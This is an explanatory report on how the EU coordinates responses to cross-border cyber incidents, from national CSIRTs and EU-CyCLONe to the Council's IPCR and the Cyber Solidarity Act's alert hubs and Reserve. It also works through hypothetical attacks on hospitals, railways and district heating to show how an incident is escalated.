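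Article 19 of NIS2 added a second kind of peer review, which covers a country's wider cybersecurity arrangements and can include its CSIRT. Experts from at least two other member states examine the country's laws, resources or ability to handle incidents through visits and document exchanges. They write a report with recommendations. The country can comment on the draft and decides whether to publish the final report.

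States volunteer for these reviews. That makes it easier for a government to admit weaknesses, but it also lets a government with something to hide stay away. The results can remain confidential, so the public has no reliable ranking of the teams. A team's absence from the EU CSIRTs Network's collection of advisories doesn't indicate its skill, because the collection links to teams from only 11 member states and the network describes its list as under construction. A country's size is also a poor guide to its teams' skill. Luxembourg is one of the smallest member states, but its CIRCL team helps develop MISP, software that teams across Europe can use.

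The network can make up for some of the differences between teams. In the Ivanti case, a team with few specialists could have translated CERT-EU's advisory instead of analysing the flaws itself. Local knowledge is harder to get from other countries. Someone still has to find out which local organisations use the product, contact them and help those already breached. A team that can't do this will also have little to tell the others, so the network will lack information about countries that may need the most help.

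ENISA's secretariat is also small for its job. The agency planned 15 full-time posts in 2025 for all its work on operational cooperation, which covers both networks, their platforms and its international relations. After absences, it had the equivalent of 11.3 people. In a major incident, both networks would need the same few people at once. ENISA concluded from the year that it needed to reinforce the secretariat with national experts on loan and train other staff to help at peak times. The network's leadership made the same point.

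### The limits of voluntary sharing

Article 15 of NIS2 gives the network the task of exchanging information but doesn't specify which team must share what, or by when. In the Blueprint, the Council of the European Union describes everyday exchange as voluntary. The duty to notify other states in Article 23 is firmer, but it also leaves room for judgment.

Voluntary sharing lets teams discuss a suspicion before they have proof and choose partners they trust. If the law required them to share everything, they might write less down or wait until they were certain. But George-Marius Hyzler, who led the European Court of Auditors' audit, told Eunews that without timely and usable information the networks "lose much of their added value".

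The Ivanti case and the airport attack of September 2025 suggest that when sharing is voluntary, teams most readily share the least sensitive information, though two cases can't prove it. The Ivanti flaws were public, and teams could warn about them without revealing anything about a victim. In the airport case, a company and police investigators held the useful facts, and no affected state notified the others. Governments also have other reasons to withhold information, including national security.

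According to EuRepoC, the Commission's January 2026 proposal would have ENISA take an active part in the CSIRTs Network and build shared collections of threat information with bodies such as Europol. ENISA could then add its own findings to the discussion. It would still depend on national teams to learn what happens inside a hospital or a power company, unless their governments also agreed to share more with it.

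## What does EU-CyCLONe add between technicians and ministers?

The teams in the CSIRTs Network can work out how an attacker got in and how to remove them. EU-CyCLONe brings together the national officials who have to turn those technical findings into what ministers need to know, such as how many hospitals can't admit patients, how long that will last and which decisions can't wait.

Suppose ransomware locks the servers of a company that runs laboratory software for hospitals in Austria, Slovenia and Croatia. The technical teams find that the attackers got in through an unpatched remote access product and that restoring the data from backups will take six days. To advise a health minister, a crisis manager also has to find out which hospitals use the software, whether they can handle urgent blood tests by hand, and for how long. If they can manage for two days, the minister has that long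 to decide whether to postpone planned operations or send samples elsewhere. Laboratories in Hungary might have room for the samples, but the Austrian crisis manager will only know that if someone in Hungary shares the information.

### Members and chair

Each member state sends representatives of its cyber crisis management authority to EU-CyCLONe. The Commission's draft directive, reproduced in *NIS 2 Directive, Proposal 16.12.2020*, would also have made the Commission and ENISA permanent members. In the final law, ENISA only provides the secretariat and tools, and the Commission is a full member only when a large-scale incident threatens services covered by NIS2.

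A potential large-scale incident is enough for the Commission to join EU-CyCLONe as a member, so it can join before anyone knows how bad the damage is. Article 16 doesn't specify who decides that this condition has been met, but the practical difference may be small, since the Commission takes part as an observer the rest of the time. Its presence is also useful because, under the Blueprint, it passes information between EU-CyCLONe and the EU's crisis bodies for particular sectors.

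Article 16 doesn't mention a chair and leaves the network to adopt its own rules of procedure. According to ENISA's *EU CyCLONe*, the chair comes from the country holding the Council Presidency, so it changes every six months. The government that chairs the crisis managers is therefore usually the one that decides whether to activate the IPCR, which should shorten the route to ministers. But each new chair has to learn the job, so continuity depends largely on ENISA's small secretariat. The chair may also have an emergency at home. Ireland holds the Presidency in the second half of 2026, and attackers hit Irish supermarkets that November.

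### Tasks without command

Under Article 16(3), EU-CyCLONe has five tasks. It should improve preparedness for large-scale incidents and develop a shared picture of them. It should assess their consequences and propose ways to limit the damage. It should also coordinate the response and support political decisions about it. If a country asks, it should discuss that country's national response plan.

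None of these tasks involves giving orders. If attackers were using one product to break into power companies across Europe, EU-CyCLONe could propose that every state have it disconnected. Each government would still decide for itself, and one might have good reason to refuse if its power companies couldn't run without the product.

The rule on national plans lets a government with a poor plan avoid discussing it, a weakness similar to that of the voluntary peer reviews of technical teams. After a crisis, EU-CyCLONe should give the CSIRTs Network, the Cooperation Group and the Council a list of lessons learnt. It can also ask ENISA to review an incident, though the state concerned must approve.

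### Officers, executives and situation reports

Two groups of national officials take part. Officers are the working-level contacts, and executives are the senior officials above them. ENISA helps organise the CySOPex exercises for officers and the BlueOLEx exercises for executives. The Blueprint also calls for an up-to-date list of contact details for both groups. In the laboratory example, a Slovenian officer might need it to reach a Croatian colleague in the middle of the night.

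The network doesn't appear to have published the operating procedures that set out its modes of operation. NIS2 and the Blueprint do show how its work changes as an incident gets worse:

| Situation | What EU-CyCLONe does | The Commission's role |
|---|---|---|
| No large-scale incident in prospect | Members exchange information voluntarily, prepare and train | Observer |
| Potential or ongoing large-scale incident | Assesses consequences, proposes measures, coordinates between states and briefs the Council | Full member if the incident has, or is likely to have, a significant impact on services covered by NIS2 |
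| IPCR fully activated | Continues this work, contributes to the reports for ministers and may join their crisis meetings if the Presidency invites it | Same condition |

EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs Network decide independently when to activate. This is sensible because some incidents need only one of them. A quiet espionage campaign may take technicians months to investigate without disrupting anything, while a faulty software update may stop trains even though it is easy to diagnose. Governments can also share a significant incident in EU-CyCLONe, so the network can meet without waiting for a large-scale one.

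During a crisis, EU-CyCLONe's main product is its situation report. The CSIRTs Network, with ENISA's support, combines the national teams' reports and gives the result to EU-CyCLONe, which has to add the consequences. Neither NIS2 nor the Blueprint contains a template for the report. The Council of the European Union does specify that when the IPCR is fully active, EU-CyCLONe should inform ministers of the incident's impact, its possible consequences, and the measures for response and recovery.

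For the laboratory attack, a useful report would give the number of hospitals affected in each country, when they would have to postpone operations, what each government had done and what help was still missing. EU-CyCLONe can also summarise for the Council what governments are telling the public. If Austria told patients to stay away from hospitals while Slovenia told them to attend as normal, ministers would want to know before journalists asked about it.

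### Are the network's own reports public?

Every 18 months EU-CyCLONe must send the European Parliament and the Council a report assessing its work, but Article 16 doesn't require it to publish the report. The first report, EU-CyCLONe (2024), is dated 17 July 2024, the day it was due. The second was due by 17 January 2026. The Council document, EU-CyCLONe (2026), is dated 4 February and was meant for a meeting of the Council's cyber working party on 16 February.

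The Austrian parliament's register of EU documents lists both. Its entry for the first report shows no restriction, but an annex to the second, called "Timeline", is marked LIMITE. Council documents marked this way aren't classified, but officials may not make them public without the Council's permission. Members of the European Parliament and national officials can therefore judge the network in more detail than the public can. If the annex shows when the network acted in real incidents, it is the part outsiders most need, because the figures ENISA publishes are mostly about platform use and meetings.

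### Why has no government declared a large-scale incident?

According to CNA's account of the 2026 audit, no state had reported a large-scale incident since 2016, so the full escalation procedure had never been used for a real attack. Technical teams, crisis managers and ministers had each dealt with serious incidents, but no incident labelled large-scale had gone through all three levels.

The ten-year period makes the record look slightly worse than it is. The Commission put the definition in the Blueprint of September 2017, but it became binding EU law only when NIS2 entered into force in January 2023. Governments then had until October 2024 to transpose the directive. But the airport attack of September 2025 came after all these dates, and nobody applied the label to it.

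Under NIS2, a government must, where appropriate, tell other affected states about a significant incident, but no article requires it to declare that the incident is large-scale. EU-CyCLONe has no explicit power to declare this on a government's behalf either. Under the Blueprint, the CSIRTs Network should advise EU-CyCLONe on whether an incident may qualify as large-scale, but this leaves open who makes the final decision.

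The lack of a common severity scale makes the decision harder. A scale is due by June 2027 and should build on existing classifications that technical teams know, but it won't be enough unless EU-CyCLONe also decides which level counts as large-scale. The lack of a scale would explain disputes over borderline cases better than it explains ten years without a single declaration.

Doubt about cross-border effects is probably more important. A government knows what has happened at home, but to apply the two-country test it also needs to know how badly another country has suffered. According to dpa-AFX's *EU nicht genug gegen Cyberangriffe gewappnet*, Germany, Belgium and Ireland failed to notify ENISA and the other members of the airport attack. Brussels is Belgium's main airport, so Belgium could argue convincingly that the impact there was significant. But it would have needed details from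 Berlin or Dublin to show that a second country was also significantly affected. The governments had to share information before they could classify the incident, and the lack of a classification may have made sharing seem less urgent.

The news coverage gave all three governments enough reason to ask each other. The definition doesn't require certainty either, because the Commission can join EU-CyCLONe, and the CSIRTs Network can advise it, when a large-scale incident is only "potential". So doubt about the other country is a weak excuse for not raising the matter.

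Some governments may also be using a stricter definition than the one in the law. According to Eunews, the auditors describe an incident as large-scale when it hits more than one country and is too much for any of them to handle alone. NIS2 requires only one of the two. Under the auditors' wording, the airport attack would count only if it had also exceeded a government's ability to respond, which seems doubtful because airlines kept passengers moving by checking some of them in by hand. If the EU's own auditors summarise the test this way, a duty officer could easily do the same.

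Reluctance is the hardest explanation to test, since a government is unlikely to admit to it. Admitting that an attack exceeds national capacity is embarrassing and may encourage the attacker. A declaration under the two-country test requires no such admission, but it could still bring the Commission into the network as a full member and draw attention from other governments, with no guaranteed benefit. A state may also withhold information if sharing it would harm national security, as dpa-AFX notes, although that exemption applies to particular information and doesn't stop a government from saying that an incident is serious.

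### Many small attacks

The classification also works badly for harm that builds up over time, such as the strain EuRepoC found in 2025 from many operations that each fell below the large-scale threshold. The researchers point out that EU law doesn't define these cumulative effects in any detail.

The problem comes from the wording of Article 6, which defines an incident as "an event" and a large-scale incident as a single incident that passes one of the two tests. Suppose a criminal group attacks 40 hospitals in ten countries over three months, and each hospital cancels its appointments for two days. Every government can cope with the attacks in its own country, and no single attack has a significant impact in two countries. Under NIS2, there would be 40 reports of significant incidents and no large-scale one, although the hospitals had cancelled 80 days of appointments between them.

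A government could argue that attacks by one group using one software flaw are a single incident. That argument is weaker if the attackers used different methods, and it fails if the attacks came from unrelated groups. The Commission's rules for digital companies combine repeated incidents with the same apparent cause, but only within one company. No similar rule combines incidents across countries for crisis management.

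EuRepoC's figures don't prove that such strain has reached the level of a crisis. The rise in the number of targets is good evidence that attacks are spreading, but it doesn't measure how badly each target suffered. The researchers' point about the law still holds, because a system that looks only for one big incident can miss a serious campaign of small ones.

EU-CyCLONe could address this without a new law. Its members already exchange information about smaller incidents, and Article 16(5) requires the network to report trends to the Cooperation Group. The number of affected organisations will be a factor in the severity scale, and the network could count them across a whole campaign.

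If every series of attacks counted as large-scale, the network would always be in crisis mode, because ransomware groups are active all year, and governments would soon stop taking the label seriously. A separate, lower level for long campaigns would be safer, because it would let crisis managers look at the combined damage without having to declare an emergency.

### An agreement still missing

EU-CyCLONe needs technical facts from the CSIRTs Network, but the auditors said the lack of a formal agreement between the two hampers their cooperation. NIS2 requires the networks to agree on procedures but sets no deadline. In the June 2025 Blueprint, the Council told them to do so "without delay".

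Under the Blueprint, when an incident could become large-scale, the CSIRTs Network should share "appropriate information" with EU-CyCLONe and provide technical assessments. The Council didn't specify how soon or in what form the network should do this, or who in the network decides that an incident could become large-scale. In the laboratory example, the technicians might suspect on Monday that recovery will take six days but prefer to confirm it before telling anyone. If they finish on Wednesday, the hospitals will already have used up their two days of spare capacity.

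Confidentiality labels could cause another delay. If the Croatian team marks its findings TLP:AMBER, a crisis manager in a separate Slovenian ministry might count as neither a colleague nor a client of the Slovenian team. The team would then need Croatia's permission to share the findings. An agreement between the networks could settle this in advance for every member state. The problem is smaller in countries such as Belgium, where the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium both publishes technical warnings and acts as the crisis management authority.

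The two networks work together in practice, and their joint sessions and exercise in 2025 will have helped people get to know each other. But that knowledge is easily lost when the chair changes twice a year and national staff move on. EU-CyCLONe also had until 20 June 2026 to produce detailed diagrams showing who sends which information to whom and who takes each decision. The audit covered 2022 to 2025, so its criticism doesn't show whether the network met that deadline. The diagrams could fix much of the problem if officials used them in exercises.

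### The Commission's Cyber Situation Centre

The auditors also criticised an overlap between ENISA and the Commission's Cyber Situation Centre, which both monitor cyber threats. The Commission set up the centre in 2022 and runs it with outside providers, according to Muncaster. The Blueprint gives ENISA a "central role" in helping states and EU institutions reach a shared picture of the situation. It lists ENISA and the Commission as actors, but not the centre.

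The Commission understandably wants its own analysts, because it helps write the reports that ministers read when the IPCR is running. It is only an observer in the CSIRTs Network, so it may not see everything the national teams know. A second group of analysts can also catch the first group's mistakes, but only if it has different information. If both mainly search the same news reports and attackers' announcements, the EU pays twice for the same facts. The two groups could also arrive at different counts of the organisations affected, and officials would have to work out which was right while the attack was still going on.

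In its reply to the auditors, the Commission pointed to its proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which would give ENISA more capacity to help states understand and respond to incidents. That would address ENISA's shortage of staff, but it would increase the overlap unless the Commission also narrowed the work of its own centre.

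## How does a cyber crisis reach ministers?

EU-CyCLONe can tell ministers how much damage an attack is doing, but it can't call them together. That is mainly up to the government holding the Council Presidency, which can activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). The EU set out a plan to connect technicians and crisis managers to ministers in its 2017 Blueprint, and again in the 2025 Blueprint that replaced it.

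### The 2017 Blueprint

The European Commission's *coordinated response to large-scale cybersecurity incidents and crises* (2017) gave the technical, operational and political levels the same aims of responding effectively, sharing situational awareness and agreeing on what to tell the public. Each level would keep the one above it informed and receive guidance and decisions in return.

National teams were to give ENISA technical details within 24 hours of detecting an incident. The chair of the CSIRTs Network would then write a situation report with ENISA's help, and the CSIRT of the country holding the Presidency would deliver it to the Presidency, the Commission and the High Representative. The 2025 Blueprint sets no equivalent deadline for national teams.

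The 2017 plan lacked a standing network of crisis managers and formal backing from governments. It covered the response to a crisis but little of the preparation and none of the recovery. It also treated a large-scale incident and a crisis as the same thing, so it had little to offer for an attack that needed crisis managers but not ministers. The European Commission pointed out that the EU had no regular, coordinated reports on cyber incidents, which the Presidency would need to notice a crisis developing.

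By 2025 there were also more bodies to coordinate. In *New Cyber Blueprint to Scale Up the EU Cybersecurity Crisis Management* (2025), ENISA welcomed the revision partly because it clarified how these bodies should work together. ENISA said the revision was needed because cyber threats were changing, and that geopolitics made it more urgent.

### How the IPCR works

The Council approved the IPCR in 2013 and gave it its current legal form in December 2018. The Council of the EU's *EU Integrated Political Crisis Response Arrangements* (2018) defines a crisis as a situation with such a wide impact or such political significance that it needs timely coordination "at Union political level". This test has no numerical threshold and doesn't depend on the NIS2 categories. The Presidency can therefore activate the IPCR for an attack that no government has called large-scale, and need not activate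 it for one that clearly is.

The arrangements have two modes of activation, and a lighter option that involves no activation at all:

| Stage | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring page | The Council's General Secretariat, in agreement with the Presidency | Governments and EU bodies share existing reports on a restricted web platform |
| Information sharing | The Presidency, or the General Secretariat, the Commission and the EEAS together in consultation with the Presidency | The Commission and the EEAS write analytical reports, and the Presidency may hold round tables to see whether full activation is needed |
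| Full activation | The Presidency | The reports continue, and round tables draft proposals for the Council to decide on |

Any member state can invite the Presidency to activate the IPCR, but the Presidency doesn't have to agree. It can also switch between the two modes at any time.

The analytical reports, called Integrated Situational Awareness and Analysis (ISAA) reports, combine national and EU information into one account of the crisis and how it might develop. The Presidency sets out what ministers need to know. Member states need only "endeavour" to contribute, and the EU treaties let a government withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. If a state has kept details of an attack from the CSIRTs Network, activating the IPCR doesn't oblige it to reveal them to ministers.

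The Presidency convenes informal meetings called round tables. It must invite the Commission, the EEAS and the office of the President of the European Council, where national leaders meet. It can also invite affected governments, outside experts and other countries. A round table cannot decide on a response, so its proposals go to the Council.

At the political level, member states' ambassadors to the EU often deal with the crisis before ministers do. Their committee, Coreper, oversees the IPCR by default and can meet more quickly than ministers. The European Council President's office takes part from the start, so a crisis can also go beyond ministers to heads of government.

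### The solidarity clause

The Presidency must immediately activate the IPCR in full mode if a member state invokes the solidarity clause, Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The clause commits the EU and its members to act together if one of them suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster. The IPCR must stay in full mode for as long as the invocation remains active.

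The clause doesn't mention cyberattacks, but one that caused deaths or cut off a large city's water supply could reasonably count as a man-made disaster. It might also count as terrorism, depending on who did it and why. An attack that only stole data or cancelled trains for a day would be much harder to fit. To invoke the clause, a government would also have to admit publicly that it needed help, which makes it an unlikely first step.

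### Has the IPCR ever handled a cyber crisis?

The Council appears never to have activated its Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) for a cyber crisis. It first activated the IPCR in October 2015, for the refugee and migration crisis. Before and after that, it used monitoring pages to follow events such as the Ebola outbreak, the earthquake in Nepal and the conflicts in Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Croatian Presidency activated the IPCR in information-sharing mode in late January 2020 and moved to full activation in early March. The French Presidency fully activated it in February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

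In its 2018 decision, the Council of the EU mentioned cyberattacks only as a theme of IPCR exercises. The auditors found that no state had reported a large-scale incident since 2016, which also suggests that the IPCR had not been activated for a cyberattack. This isn't conclusive, because activation doesn't require an incident to be labelled large-scale. The Presidency must inform the European Parliament whenever it activates the IPCR, so a cyber activation would have been hard to keep secret. However, the Council could have opened a monitoring page for a cyberattack without the public knowing.

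The IPCR has shown that it can run for a long time and cover many policy areas at once. But the crises it was used for, including migration, a pandemic and a war, developed over weeks or longer, while an attack on shared software can stop services in several countries within an hour. The IPCR has not been tested in a crisis that fast outside exercises.

### The 2025 Blueprint, stage by stage

The 2025 Blueprint covers every stage of a crisis. Preparedness is continuous, so it needs no trigger. NIS2 requires national crisis plans, but the other preparedness measures are recommendations, such as a yearly programme of exercises and a test of the Blueprint at the next Cyber Europe, ENISA's large exercise. The Council of the European Union also wants the EU bodies and networks to agree by the end of 2027 on secure tools for calls, messages and documents. Governments should have a fallback for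 a crisis in which the internet or telephone networks fail, since an attack could disable the tools they use to coordinate.

National teams, crisis managers and sector authorities can all raise the alarm when they have information pointing to a possible large-scale incident. The Cyber Solidarity Act requires Cross-Border Cyber Hubs to pass such information to national authorities and the Commission without undue delay. Each network then decides for itself whether to activate.

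The response depends on whether the IPCR is fully activated. If it isn't, national teams and crisis managers do most of the work, and the Council can ask the Commission, the High Representative or EU-CyCLONe for a briefing. The Council can also decide on its own measures, including diplomatic ones. With full activation, all of this continues and the Presidency also holds round tables, where participants can identify a gap in the response, ask an EU body to address it and have that body report back.

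The Commission's task is to connect the cyber response with crisis arrangements in the affected sectors. Aviation, for example, has a crisis coordination cell, and health has an early warning system. But in an annex, the Council of the European Union lists no crisis mechanism for drinking water, public administration or digital infrastructure. If an attack disrupted cloud services or water companies, the Commission would have no EU sector body to call on and would depend more on EU-CyCLONe and national ministries.

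Recovery has no formal starting point. Governments, the networks, private companies and, where relevant, the police should work together to restore the most important services first. The networks should also learn from the EU's incident reviews, and ENISA should use the lessons in later exercises. The Presidency decides when to deactivate the IPCR, but the Blueprint doesn't say who declares a cyber crisis over. The Commission should review the Blueprint with member states at least once every four years.

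### Who speaks to the public?

Under the 2017 Blueprint, the political level was supposed to agree on a common strategy for communicating with the public during a cyber crisis. In the 2025 version, the Council of the European Union describes informing the population as a national competence and asks governments, the Commission and the High Representative to coordinate "to the extent possible". An informal network of crisis communicators from national governments and EU bodies can help, and ENISA can support governments that ask for it.

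This works well for advice that depends on local conditions. A Portuguese minister is better placed than anyone in Brussels to tell people which hospitals in Lisbon are open. It works less well for technical advice, because the instructions for removing a malicious update should be the same in every country. If one government tells companies to switch off a product and another tells them to leave it running, companies operating in both countries won't know which instruction to follow, and nobody at EU level has the power to decide.

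### How do the military and NATO come in?

The EU's two main forums for military cyber cooperation are MICNET, which links military response teams, and the Cyber Commanders Conference, which brings together the commanders of national cyber forces. The Blueprint doesn't place either of them in the chain from technicians to ministers, but it recommends that EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs Network look for ways to work with them, particularly through joint meetings.

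A government may use military cyber teams to respond to an attack on civilian systems. The Council has invited affected governments that do this in a large-scale incident to inform both EU-CyCLONe and the EEAS, but only if the user and the provider of the teams agree to share the information. Crisis managers in a neighbouring country might therefore not know that a military team was already working on the same malware.

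NATO is involved mainly through the High Representative, who should pass it information when relevant. The Commission and the High Representative should also set up points of contact with NATO for a cyber crisis and consider a joint staff exercise. The Blueprint repeatedly requires that this cooperation be "inclusive" and "non-discriminatory". Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta belong to the EU but not to NATO, so an exchange limited to members of both would leave them out.

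None of this brings in NATO automatically. A cyberattack on a NATO member could lead the allies to consult under Article 4 of the NATO treaty or, in an extreme case, to invoke collective defence under Article 5. The allies make those decisions themselves, whether or not the EU has activated the IPCR.

### What did the member states change?

Ministers adopted the new Blueprint 102 days after the Commission proposed it, which ENISA called "record speed". They changed a good deal in that time. The published texts show the differences but not which governments asked for them:

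| Subject | Commission draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| When a cyber crisis exists | Decided through the IPCR procedure | Defined by its effects, with no body named to decide |
| Response | Guidance mostly for crises established under the IPCR | Guidance for large-scale incidents too, with or without full activation |
| Public communication | Coordinated by the Council | A national competence, coordinated where possible |
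| Common terms for incidents | A general taxonomy from the Cooperation Group within 12 months | A severity scale from EU-CyCLONe within 24 months |
| Secure messaging | Tools based on Matrix, an open messaging protocol | Any open protocol meeting certain conditions |
| Internet address lookups (DNS) | Use of at least one EU-based service, such as DNS4EU | No recommendation |
| Pressure on hostile states | Better use of economic tools such as trade bans | No mention of trade bans |
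| NATO | Possible links between EU and NATO information systems, and an exercise that could involve Article 4 or 5 | Secure communication tools, and an exercise without reference to either article |

The first two changes matter most for escalation. Under the European Commission draft, an incident would have become a cyber crisis only once the Presidency activated the IPCR. That would have made clear who decides, but most of the response guidance would have gone unused until then. The adopted version lets the networks follow the guidance without waiting for the Presidency. However, nobody is now responsible for declaring a cyber crisis, a problem that already affects large-scale incidents. On balance the change is an improvement, because a delayed response is worse than uncertainty about whether an incident is officially a crisis.

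Several changes to the draft favoured national governments. The draft recognised their primary responsibility for "national cyber crises", while the final text extends it to cybersecurity incidents and cyber crises in general. The European Commission's draft left member states out of the annexed table showing who acts at each stage. The Council put them in the first row and marked them as involved at every stage. The final text also adds "upon request" to ENISA's task of helping to handle incidents, but the Cybersecurity Act already set that limit.

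The final text proposes somewhat less integration with NATO than the draft did. Computer Weekly's *European Union calls for more cyber data-sharing with Nato* linked the draft to fears that a cyberattack would form part of a wider geopolitical crisis, with possible flashpoints around Ukraine, Moldova or the Baltic states. The final text keeps the contacts and exercises but drops the idea of connecting EU and NATO systems, and adds a reference to states' different information-sharing standards. The Council also added to civilian and military cooperation in some ways, by asking the two networks to report back on their contacts with military bodies and proposing a joint exercise for civilian and military cyber teams.

 

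### An attack on the railways, hour by hour

Suppose that on a Tuesday in March 2027, during Lithuania's Council Presidency, a malicious update disables the software that railways in Czechia, Slovakia and Poland use to direct trains. The Czech rail operator confirms the attack at 05:15. In the table, "discretionary" includes steps that the Blueprint only recommends.

| Time | Step | Obligatory or discretionary? |
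|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 07:00 | The Czech operator sends its early warning, which is due by 05:15 on Wednesday | Obligatory |
| 09:00 | The Czech CSIRT shares indicators of compromise in the CSIRTs Network | Discretionary |
| 09:30 | The Czech authorities inform Slovakia, Poland and ENISA | Obligatory "where appropriate" |
| 11:00 | The CSIRTs Network activates and advises EU-CyCLONe that the incident may be large-scale | Discretionary |
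| 13:00 | EU-CyCLONe activates and starts a situation report | Discretionary |
| 13:00 | The Commission becomes a full member of EU-CyCLONe | Automatic once the NIS2 condition is met |
| 16:00 | The General Secretariat opens a monitoring page with Lithuania's agreement | Discretionary |
| Wednesday 08:00 | With trains still stopped, Lithuania consults the Commission, the High Representative and the three governments | Obligatory before it activates the IPCR |
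| 09:00 | Lithuania activates information sharing | Discretionary |
| 09:30 | Lithuania informs Coreper and the European Parliament, and work on the ISAA reports begins | Obligatory |
| 15:00 | Lithuania holds a round table | Discretionary, though it must invite the Commission and the EEAS |
| 21:00 | Power stations report low coal stocks, and Lithuania moves to full activation | Discretionary |
| Thursday 10:00 | A round table drafts proposals for moving urgent freight by road | Obligatory if proposals are needed |
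| 16:00 | Ministers meet and agree on a joint plan | Discretionary |
| Friday 05:15 | The Czech operator's full incident notification is due | Obligatory |

The company must report the incident, and analytical reports must follow once Lithuania activates the IPCR. Between those two steps, the incident moves up only because officials choose to pass it on. The only hard deadlines in the table apply to the company, so the CSIRTs Network could have waited until Thursday to advise EU-CyCLONe without missing one.

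Ministers also meet 13 hours before the operator's full notification is due. They must rely on what the operator and national teams have shared early, so a country that waits for the formal reports will have little to contribute.

Rail has no EU crisis mechanism of its own, so the freight plan is harder to prepare. The Commission could use a general network of transport contact points, but each government would still have to open its roads and depots to the extra lorries.

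Slovakia could shorten the process by invoking the solidarity clause on Wednesday morning, if it could argue that the stoppage amounted to a disaster. Lithuania would then have to go straight to full activation. Ministers could still disagree about what to do, and the trains would not run again until the technical teams had repaired the software.

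## What help can the EU give a member state under attack?

A government that has warned its neighbours about an attack may still lack the people to stop it. The EU's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) provides shared resources for such cases.

The Cyber Solidarity Act sets up three instruments. An alert system connects "cyber hubs" that look for signs of attack. An emergency mechanism pays for security tests before an attack and for help during one. It includes the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which consists of response services that private companies have agreed in advance to provide. A review mechanism allows ENISA to study an incident afterwards. Member states choose whether to join the hubs, must ask for help before they receive any, and can block a review of an incident that concerns them.

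### The cyber hubs

The European Cybersecurity Alert System is supposed to find attacks early, ideally before any victim has reported one. A state that wants to take part names a National Cyber Hub, which can be its CSIRT, its crisis management authority or another body under its control. The hub collects threat information from public bodies and companies and analyses it. Where the law allows, this can include logs, the records that computers keep of their own activity.

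Three or more states can then connect their national hubs in a Cross-Border Cyber Hub. Suppose computers at power companies in three countries start contacting the same unfamiliar internet address. Each national hub would see only one odd connection and might ignore it, but the shared hub would see the same connection at three power companies and could warn the rest of the sector.

States that join a hub accept a firmer duty to share information than they do in the CSIRTs Network. They must sign a written agreement to exchange relevant information, such as near misses and indicators of compromise. The agreement also sets the conditions for sharing, but the members write these themselves, which leaves them some room to withhold information. Still, a few governments that already trust each other may accept a commitment that the 27 member states would not agree to as a group.

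A warning could, however, stay inside one group of countries. To prevent this, the hubs must make cooperation agreements with each other and agree with the CSIRTs Network on what to share and how. ENISA had until 5 February 2026 to issue guidelines on common formats, so that one hub's systems could read another's data.

The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC), which manages much of the EU's cybersecurity funding, buys the hubs' equipment jointly with the states. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running a national hub's equipment. For a cross-border hub, it pays up to 75% of the purchase cost and up to half of the running costs. If three states bought €8 million of equipment and spent €2 million a year running it, together they would pay at least €2 million at the start and €1 million a year. A state that takes EU money for its national hub must join a cross-border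 one within two years, or it gets no further support for its hub until it joins.

### Delays at ATHENA and ENSOC

The European Court of Auditors examined two of the hubs, ATHENA and ENSOC, in Special Report 19/2026, *Detecting and responding to cybersecurity incidents*. According to Eunews, procurement delays had kept both from starting operations. The cooperation agreements, a common classification system and the necessary technical standards were also missing, and the auditors concluded that the alert system was not yet operational.

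Two hubs are too few to judge the rest by, and a national hub can help its own country before it joins a shared one. The missing agreements and standards are more serious because they affect every hub that wants to exchange data with another. Some of that work may not have been late, though, because ENISA's guidelines weren't due until after the period the audit covered.

The buying procedure probably didn't help, because it has many steps and requires several governments to agree. The ECCC first invites states to apply and selects a group. It then signs an agreement with them on how they will use the equipment, and only after that can the purchase begin.

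Euronews' *The EU spent billions on a cyberattack shield* (2026) describes the system as still not fully switched on after roughly 20 months. Those months seem to run to the article's publication in September 2026, but the period the auditors examined ended some months earlier, so the description may leave out progress made this year. The "billions" in the headline also seems too high. The act sets aside about €1.37 billion for all cybersecurity work from 2021 to 2027 under the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology, and the hubs receive only part of that.

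In October 2023, before the act became law, the Court suggested that the Commission estimate the cost of setting up and running the emergency mechanism and the hubs, then called the Cyber Shield, according to the news agency Agence Europe.

Organisations that win an EU cybersecurity grant must assess who owns and controls any third party they pass money to. The auditors also found that the ECCC doesn't verify these assessments, and warned that this could expose sensitive infrastructure and data. The risk would be especially high at a hub, where an intruder could learn which companies had security problems and what the authorities knew about them.

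The Commission's main answer to the auditors is a stronger ENISA. That could help with the missing standards, for which ENISA is partly responsible, but it would do little about the procurement delays, because the ECCC and the states buy the equipment.

### Asking the Reserve for help

The Reserve is for a state that has already found an attack and needs more people to deal with it. Suppose ransomware disables the control systems of a district heating company in Latvia that serves 40,000 homes in January. The company has called in its IT contractor, but nobody there has rebuilt this kind of system before.

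The company can't apply to the Reserve directly. It has to convince a national CSIRT or cyber crisis management authority in its country to apply on its behalf. CERT-EU can apply on behalf of the EU's own institutions, and equivalent authorities in certain countries outside the EU can apply too.

The authority must also have taken all appropriate steps of its own, which can include sending technicians. A state therefore can't use the Reserve as a substitute for having a response team. On Monday at 10:00, after Latvian specialists have spent a night at the plant, the authority sends its request through Latvia's single point of contact. The request has to cover:

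- the company affected, the likely impact and the risk of the attack spreading to other member states
- the service needed and how the authority plans to use it
- what Latvia has already done about the incident
- any other support available to the company, where relevant.

ENISA runs the Reserve for the Commission and assesses requests from member states. It first checks that the incident qualifies and that the state has taken the measures expected of it. It then decides what kind of help is appropriate, and for how long, based on the incident's severity, its cross-border effects and the type of organisation affected. Essential entities have priority over important ones. If two requests are otherwise equal, a member state's request comes before one from an EU institution or a country outside the EU.

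| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The CSIRT or crisis management authority, through the single point of contact | None |
| Informing other states | The requesting state tells the CSIRTs Network and, where appropriate, EU-CyCLONe | None |
| Decision | ENISA | Without delay, and at most 48 hours after the request |
| Start of work | The private provider, under an agreement with the authority | None in the act, though providers must be able to work at short notice |
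| Report on the results | The authority that received the help | Two months after the support ends |

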